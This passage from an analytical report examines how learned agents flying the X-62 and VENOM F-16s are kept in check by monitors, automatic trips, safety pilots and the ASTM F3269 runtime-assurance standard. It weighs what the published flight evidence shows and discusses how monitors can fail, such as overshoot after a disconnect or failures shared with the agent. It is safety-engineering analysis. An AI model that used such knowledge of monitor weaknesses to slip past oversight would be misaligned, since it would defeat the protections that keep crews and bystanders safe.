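Hobbs and colleagues make a similar comparison with elevators. It is acceptable for elevator doors to reopen sometimes for no reason if they never close on a person, whereas in a fighter even a few false alarms can be unacceptable. When an agent is flying, engineers can accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed dangers, although the agent will win few fights if the safety system keeps taking control from it in the middle of a turn.

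Earlier intervention can't make up for the whole difference. An agent that needed one rescue an hour would match the pilots' crash rate only if no more than one rescue in 3.5 million failed. It isn't realistic to expect the safety system to be that reliable, so training has to make rescues rare.

### What happens after the recovery

Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of backup a recovery controller. They distinguish it from a reversionary controller, which takes over when the primary controller misbehaves and completes the remaining tasks, perhaps less well. An aircraft with no one aboard may need a reversionary controller that can fly home and land, which would be much harder to verify than the single roll and pull that Auto-GCAS performs.

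Giving control back works for human pilots because their problem is often temporary. The Arizona student woke up, and a distracted pilot can look outside again. But if an agent dives at the ground because of a flaw in what it has learned, the flaw remains after the recovery, and the agent could dive again as soon as it regains control. Keeping it disconnected would prevent that, but something else would have to finish the flight.

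The Auto-GCAS rule of "do no harm" also depends on the pilot. When essential data fail, Auto-GCAS becomes inactive and leaves the pilot in charge. Doing the same with a learned agent would leave unverified software flying without protection. Fenn and colleagues make the more general point that designers who have a monitor simply disconnect a complex function are assuming that losing the function is less serious than letting it misbehave. That assumption is reasonable when a pilot is aboard to take over from the autopilot, but on an uncrewed aircraft, losing the function could mean losing the aircraft.

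Hook and Skoog at NASA tried to deal with this by adding a second switch for when the system's data become unreliable, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. They also included an automatic forced-landing system. Auto-GCAS offers no precedent for either.

The X-62 doesn't supply them either. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) reports that tests of autonomous aircraft usually rely on a human safety pilot who can handle any kind of misbehavior. The X-62 uses the same arrangement and adds automatic trips.

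### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but designers may also apply it to crewed ones. A person can be either the untrusted function or the backup. Its main requirements for the trusted parts are:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check that incoming data are valid and consistent before the other parts use them |
| Monitor | Watch continuously for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state, and select a backup in time |
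| Switch | Follow only the monitor's selection, and pass on exactly one source of commands at a time |
| Backup | Use only checked data, have a command ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within its limits |

Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and the system must detect and handle failures of its own parts. When several backups are available, the monitor needs a fixed scheme for choosing among them.

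The standard also defines where the protection applies:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehavior, and D_RF is the set in which at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe. Designers may rely on runtime assurance only in conditions that belong to both sets.

The precedent has a large gap under this rule. Auto-GCAS is inactive in some conditions, such as landing and refueling. Human pilots can still fly then because the Air Force trusts them without it. The standard would require an agent protected only by Auto-GCAS to give up control before entering any of these conditions, unless engineers added other monitors and backups.

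In return, developers of the untrusted function don't need to produce the evidence normally required for aviation software and electronics. They can use a component made for cars, or a commercial one whose source code they don't have. According to ASTM, they can also upgrade the function after certification with few changes to the approval. But the standard warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

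Much of the assurance work moves to the safety system. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, say the monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level that the complex function, here the agent, would otherwise have needed. If an agent's failure could be catastrophic, all three would have to meet level A, the strictest of five. The backup can perform less well than the agent, but it has to work everywhere the agent flies. For an uncrewed fighter, the backup might have to be a level A system that can take over at any point in the flight and get the aircraft home.

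Fenn and colleagues describe a more conventional division, in which the monitor meets level A and the complex function still has to meet level C. Even level C would be difficult for a neural network to meet, because they know of no widely accepted way to estimate how often one fails or to show that it meets an assurance level. The ASTM approach avoids this problem by not relying on the network for safety, so the safety argument depends entirely on the safety system.

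### How far regulators accept it

A company that follows an industry standard doesn't automatically get a regulator's approval. ASTM stated in the 2021 edition that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. At about the same time, Nagarajan and colleagues, one of whom worked at the FAA, wrote that civil authorities still required the traditional route.

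The FAA author, Mike Vukas, also contributed one of the standard's examples, a machine-learning autopilot for a crewed aircraft. If the autopilot commands an unsafe maneuver, an automatic backup takes over, and the pilot can disengage the whole system. So FAA specialists were interested in the idea early on, but their example still had a pilot aboard.

More recent documents suggest that the industry is still making its case. ASTM (2025) announced a white paper arguing that aircraft can satisfy airworthiness rules whether a person or an automated system performs a task. The committee's chair works for Northrop Grumman, which builds military drones. AIAA (2025), the professional society for aerospace engineers, lists assurance of systems with machine-learning components among the field's gaps. In July 2026, ASTM (2026) updated a guide that helps companies explain to regulators what the automation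 does and what the pilot does, including after a failure.

None of these is a regulator's decision, and none shows that a civil authority has approved a learned pilot on the basis of runtime assurance. The Air Force doesn't have to wait for a civil authority to do so, because it approves its own aircraft.

### The VENOM F-16s

The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) moves learned agents from the one-of-a-kind X-62 to modified F-16s drawn from the ordinary fleet. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jets began flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026 to test their new equipment. An agent flew one about a month later. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agents.

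Several companies built the VENOM Autonomy Kit, which connects an agent to the flight controls and sensors. DARPA says the kit does this without changing the jet's core software. If that means the F-16's normal flight control laws are still in place, it is good for safety, because those laws already limit how hard a pilot can pull. But their limits are looser than the ones published for VISTA, and they restrict a command without disconnecting the agent or pilot giving it.

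The pilot's switch is the only protection DARPA describes. Neither DARPA nor Stassis mentions automatic trips, a safety filter or a minimum altitude, or explains what happens if the kit fails. The jets may have all of these protections, since a press release is an unlikely place to list them. Without automatic trips, though, the pilot would have to notice every dangerous maneuver and react in time.

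VENOM could also provide the most direct test of the precedent. If the jets have Auto-GCAS and it can override the kit, the system that protects human pilots would also protect a learned agent. Engineers could then compare how often it activates for the agent and for human pilots flying the same missions. DARPA and the Air Force haven't said in these announcements whether Auto-GCAS is active.

The X-62 will continue to fly alongside VENOM. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, describes it as a developmental "sandbox" that complements VENOM's tests in more operational settings, and emphasizes its 30 years of onboard protections. An agent can move from the X-62 to another aircraft with a software transfer, but its safety case is harder to move because it depends on trips and a restricted envelope that the other aircraft may not have.

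### Aircraft with no one aboard

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program will use the VENOM jets to test agents in combat beyond visual range, eventually with several aircraft at once. DARPA wants human pilots to be able to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. It says the work could support the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programs, which are developing uncrewed jets to accompany crewed fighters. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it.

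One of those questions is what replaces the safety pilot. DARPA's announcement doesn't describe a backup for the uncrewed aircraft. It leaves open whether a jet would return to base, circle or crash deliberately in a safe place if its agent failed, and who would make that choice if the jet had also lost its data link.

Civil researchers have published more detail. NASA planned to begin with a safety pilot watching the drone from the ground, then fly part of a mission without a safety pilot or a control link. Its safety case for that part would use "human equivalency," the idea that the aircraft only has to be as safe as it would be under human control.

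The German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone is simpler. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the drone crosses a geofence, the safety system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. The design needs no backup that can land the drone, but it is acceptable only because the drone flies over nearly empty land. Deliberately crashing an armed jet near friendly troops, or during takeoff from a crowded base, could be as dangerous as the agent's mistake.

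Teams of aircraft add another complication. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) notes that runtime assurance under the F3269 standard covers one drone at a time, and says its usual response to a fault is to end the flight or circle. The standard also allows a backup that keeps the aircraft working, but it doesn't provide a way to tell the other aircraft what has happened. The paper proposes that each drone's monitor report the drone's condition to the others so that the group can change its plan. In a formation of fighters, the report would also need to include which way the backup was about to turn.

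## Do the flights support what the programs claim?

The flights are good evidence that crews can test learned agents safely on the X-62. They are much weaker evidence that the automatic protections would work in an emergency, and they can't show that an agent would be safe without those protections.

Most of the official claims appear in Kohler's Air Force announcement of April 17, 2024. Their strength depends on which of these propositions they are meant to support:

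1. The aircraft was safe on these flights.
2. The protective system works, so the aircraft would survive a dangerous command.
3. The agent is safe, so it would rarely give a dangerous command.

Evidence for one claim can count against another. If an agent overloaded the jet, a safety trip fired and the safety pilot recovered the jet, that would suggest that the protective system works but that the agent isn't safe.

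| Published fact | Was the aircraft safe? | Does the protective system work? | Is the agent safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reported accident in 21 flights | Yes, on those flights | Weak evidence, because it may not have had to act | Weak evidence, because the trips and the pilot could catch mistakes |
| Safety switch unused in the dogfights | Supports this | No evidence | Some evidence, from few flights |
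| No reported violations of the training rules | Supports this | No evidence | The best evidence, but the data are unpublished |
| More than 100,000 lines of software changed | Supports this, if the changes caused no accident | Some evidence that the jet can tolerate new agent software | No evidence, and earlier flights become less relevant |

The Air Force and DARPA haven't published the number of automatic trips. We would learn more about the protective system from that number than from any of these facts.

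### Safe flight with "non-deterministic" AI

Kohler writes that the dogfights "successfully prove using non-deterministic artificial intelligence safely is possible within aerospace." A non-deterministic program can give different outputs for the same input. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested, points out that most AI models are deterministic in themselves. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same command for the same input.

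The data it receives in flight do vary, because sensors are noisy and signals drop out. According to the study, researchers lack a good theory of how corrupted data affect many AI models, and these models can fail abruptly and unexpectedly. "Hard to predict" would therefore be a better description than "non-deterministic". Some learned agents do choose partly at random between actions, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether the X-62 agents did.

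Even one safe flight would support the modest claim that safe use is "possible". But the flights had a safety pilot, automatic trips and a restricted envelope, so they don't establish that the same agents could fly safely without those protections.

Hefron described a more careful aim to Defense One, which was to show that agents could be tested safely in air combat. According to a program update quoted by DefenseScoop, this work came "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy." The team therefore had no accepted way to prove that agents would follow the safety rules, so it tested whether they did.

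### The unused safety switch

Kohler says only that pilots didn't need the safety switch during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hefron said that pilots also never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights. Aerospace America applies the claim to every flight.

An unused switch doesn't rule out automatic trips, and neither does Hefron's wording. A trip disconnects the AI, so a pilot who then flies the jet hasn't taken control from it.

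A trip count would therefore be useful even if it were embarrassing. If trips had fired 100 times and the jet had recovered every time, we could be 95 percent confident that recoveries fail less than about 3 percent of the time in similar conditions. If no trips had fired, that would be encouraging about the agents but would leave the trips untested on these flights. The best evidence for the trips probably comes from VISTA's decades of other research, but the Air Force hasn't published a record of those recoveries either.

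The number of flights also limits what the unused switch can show. Suppose a pilot would need to take over on a fraction p of flights. The chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover is

(1 − p)²¹

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.13, so at 95 percent confidence, pilots might need to take over on as many as 13 percent of flights.

Even this assumes that all 21 flights tested the agents in dogfights. If only ten did, the upper limit for dogfight flights rises to 26 percent. If the switch also went unused on the roughly two dozen similar flights that the Associated Press counted by May 2024, the limit for all the flights combined falls to about 6 percent.

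Fights on the same flight aren't independent tests, because they share an aircraft, a crew and often an agent. Counting them as independent would give a more favorable figure. With ten fights per flight, 210 fights without a takeover would put the upper limit at about 1.4 percent per fight.

The same limits apply to the report of no training-rule violations, which Valpiani repeated to The Debrief. That report is better evidence about the agents than the unused switch, but how much better depends on which rules the team checked and how precisely it measured compliance. DARPA hasn't published those details.

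### More than 100,000 changed lines

Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of "flight-critical software changes" across the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. This measures how quickly the team worked and supports the idea that the X-62's separate protections let engineers try new software without a long approval process.

The number of lines of code changed isn't evidence that the agents were safe. It is also a poor measure of how much an agent changed, since a small change to its training can alter its behavior throughout a fight. The changes also weaken the statistics above, which treat the flights as repeated tests of the same system. If the final version of an agent flew only twice, two flights without a takeover would be compatible with pilots having to take over on up to 78 percent of its flights. Flights of earlier versions still provide some evidence, but how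 much depends on what changed.

The National Academies recommend testing each substantial update to a safety-critical AI system under realistic conditions, in simulation or otherwise, before putting it into service. The X-62 team could change agents overnight because it was doing research with a safety pilot aboard. An operational squadron would need stronger evidence for each update, or a protective system that could keep the aircraft safe without relying on the agent.

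### Was this really the first?

Kohler calls the X-62 work the "first-ever use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems." That claim depends on what "autonomy" means, because NASA had put neural networks in a fighter's flight controls years earlier.

In an early project, described in *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System*, a modified F-15 used a neural network to estimate how the aircraft would respond to its controls. The flight control software used those estimates to calculate its commands.

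NASA went further in 2006 with the NF-15B, another modified F-15. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that its networks continued to learn during flight. A human pilot flew the aircraft while three networks adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands. Engineers simulated damage by freezing one half of the horizontal tail or making the aircraft less stable, and the networks tried to restore normal handling.

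The results were mixed. With part of the tail frozen, the networks improved one pilot's rating for bringing his gunsight onto a turning F-18 from 5 to 3, on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. But the other pilot's rating for pilot-induced oscillation in pitch worsened from 2 to 5 on a six-point scale. In this kind of oscillation, a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Only two pilots gave ratings, and they sometimes disagreed about whether the networks helped.

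Letting the controller learn in flight was bold because it could change after its last ground test. Engineers limited how much it could change, and safety monitors could disconnect the networks and return the aircraft to its conventional control laws. These safeguards provided runtime assurance for a learned component 16 years before learned agents flew the X-62.

The NF-15B's pilot, though, decided where to fly and how to fight, not the networks. Another near precedent came in 2020, when AI controlled the sensors and navigation systems on an Air Force U-2 spy plane while a pilot kept control of the aircraft, according to the National Academies.

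The X-62 can therefore reasonably be called the first full-sized fighter on which learned software chose the maneuvers, but it wasn't the first aircraft with machine learning in its flight controls. The NASA flights also contradict, at least as a general rule, Kohler's statement that machine learning was "historically prohibited" because of its risk and the lack of independent control. Those flights had independent control, including three ways for the pilot to disengage the system.

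DARPA's *ACE* page says the program was the first in which AI algorithms autonomously flew an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range. The NASA flights don't affect this narrower claim.

### Why testing alone can't show that an agent is safe

A common target for large airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/T rule used earlier for the light-aircraft tests, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 600 fighters, each flying 200 hours per year, would need 25,000 years to fly that many. Hobbs and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of billions of hours for verifying an autonomous control system by traditional methods.

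The 12 flights in December 2022 averaged about 1.4 hours. At that length, 21 flights would total about 30 hours, enough to set an upper limit of about one takeover per 10 hours on how often the switch is needed. That is a hundred million times the airliner limit for catastrophic failures, although a takeover is much less serious.

Runtime assurance is meant to make three billion hours of test flying unnecessary by requiring proof that the protective system is reliable, rather than the agent. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours. To keep accidents below one per billion hours, the protective system would have to fail less than once in every 10 million dangerous commands.

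Showing that by trial would take about 30 million successful recoveries in a row. If each takes ten seconds to simulate, a thousand processors running in real time could finish in three and a half days. This is feasible, unlike flying three billion hours. Engineers would still need flights to check that the simulation is accurate, and the simulated emergencies would have to resemble the ones agents cause.

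The mathematical guarantees described earlier could remove the need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, as long as the aircraft behaves like the model and the equipment works.

### What must be shown about the monitor

Showing that a monitor detects a limit doesn't show that it keeps the aircraft within that limit. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a problem NASA found with the NF-15B's original monitor. In a simulation, engineers made the neural network suddenly command maximum nose-up pitch. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft's momentum took the load factor to about 10.5 g.

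A similar test in roll was unacceptable for a different reason. The sideways load never reached its limit, so the monitor didn't act.

NASA fixed this by adding a monitor that checked the network's commands before they could produce a large load. The monitor let commands move freely within a narrow range, and let that range shift slowly because a damaged aircraft might need a large steady correction. It slowed any command that moved too fast and disconnected the network if the fast movement continued. In the simulations, this held the load to about 2.3 g.

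For the X-62, the equivalent question is how high the load factor goes after a trip fires. In the original NASA simulation, it rose another 4.5 g, about twice the 2.2 g buffer that VISTA's published 2001 limit left. The X-62 may do much better, because it is a different aircraft and its trips also monitor how fast the control surfaces move. But its safety case needs measurements of the peak load under the worst commands an agent could send, and those measurements aren't public.

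Bomben and colleagues found that NASA's new monitor caused no unnecessary disconnections in normal flying but disconnected the system a few times when pilots flew aggressively. Their summary is brief, but the Air Force and DARPA have published even less about trips during the agents' flights.

The monitor also has to be independent of the agent. The National Academies describe a design from the chipmaker NVIDIA that pairs a neural network with conventional, rule-based software. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail in one case in a million. But if 1 percent of the network's failures come from bad position data that also disables the rule-based software, both fail in about 11 cases in a million, about 10 of them because of the bad data.

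The X-62's load and speed trips appear well protected from this problem because they measure the aircraft directly and act outside the agent's software. A collision monitor that uses the same target data as the agent would be less independent.

### Did the agents earn trust?

According to DARPA, one purpose of ACE was to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust in combat autonomy performance." Calibration is the important part. A pilot who expects an agent to follow the rules in 99 percent of fights trusts it too much if it does so in only 90 percent. To measure calibration, researchers would need to know both what the pilot expects and how often the agent follows the rules.

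The L-29 experiments collected pilots' physical responses, which might show when a pilot became anxious or stopped paying attention to the agent but can't by themselves show whether the pilot's trust in it was justified. DARPA's and the Air Force's announcements don't give the results of those experiments or any trust scores from the X-62, so no public measurement supports the claim that the agents earned pilots' trust.

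The public evidence consists mostly of remarks by people in the program. Hefron told Aerospace America that flying with an agent "wasn't terribly different" from flying with a student pilot, because an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking. This comparison is only partly reassuring, since the instructor stays aboard because he doesn't yet trust the student to fly alone.

Valpiani also acknowledged that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team hadn't expected. By his definition they are still trustworthy as long as they achieve the goal and follow the rules. That standard is sensible for a fight, where a good move may surprise people. But unexpected behavior makes the safety pilot's job harder, because he has to decide within seconds whether an unfamiliar maneuver is clever or dangerous.

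The National Academies prefer the term "justified confidence", meaning confidence based on direct evidence from design and testing. They adopt a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, under which a trustworthy system must dependably do three things when people use it correctly or work with it:

| Tate's requirement | Public evidence from the X-62 |
|---|---|
| It does its job well | Officials say the agents "performed well" but withhold the dogfight results |
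| It doesn't do undesirable things | Officials report no violations of the training rules but haven't released the data |
| The people working with it use it correctly | Mostly test pilots and engineers who knew the system well |

The last row matters because the Air Force wants ordinary squadrons to fly with autonomous aircraft. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, was cautious about buying thousands of them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought fighter pilots would resist the aircraft unless they were completely satisfied that it was safe to fly with them. Test pilots' confidence is a start, but it doesn't show that fighter pilots in ordinary squadrons would be satisfied.

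### Outside reviews and the programs' replies

The National Academies' study is the most substantial outside review of how the Air Force tests AI. It covers the whole service and mentions ACE and VISTA only briefly, so it does not evaluate the X-62. It also came out before the Air Force and DARPA announced the live dogfights.

The committee wrote that the Air Force "cannot presently successfully incorporate AI-based solutions" and found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing them. The study's summary calls existing methods "ad hoc and bespoke". The test wing at Edwards had published a handbook on testing autonomous aircraft in 2020, but it deliberately left out AI.

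The committee found that individual projects generally followed sound commercial practices, but that each had to develop its own methods and standards. ACE could therefore have tested its agents very carefully without producing a standard that the next program could use. The Air Force may also have improved its process since 2023.

The committee recommended that the services monitor AI systems while they operate, which the X-62 already does, and that independent "red teams" try to make the systems fail. A dogfight opponent tries to beat the agent, but a red team might feed it misleading data or set up situations designed to make it break a safety rule. The public accounts of the X-62 flights don't describe a test like this.

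The program's leaders accept some of these criticisms. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Valpiani said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. He described safe use and training as questions the program was still investigating, which is hard to reconcile with an announcement that it had proved its point. He also told Defense One that the people working on ACE would lead testing of the uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Edwards, so their experience should carry over even without a formal standard.

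Gray went further in Kohler's announcement, saying the program's lessons apply to any task people might give an autonomous system. This is plausible for some of the testing methods, such as building up from simulated opponents to real ones. It isn't true of the safety evidence, because following the rules in a dogfight doesn't show that an agent can land or fly in traffic.

The Air Force is moving ahead before these questions are settled. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the service was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed AI-enabled aircraft, the first to be operating by 2028, even though the technology was "not fully developed". The headline of another version of Copp's story gives the usual argument for moving ahead: "It's a security risk not to have it." That may justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't make the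 agents safer.
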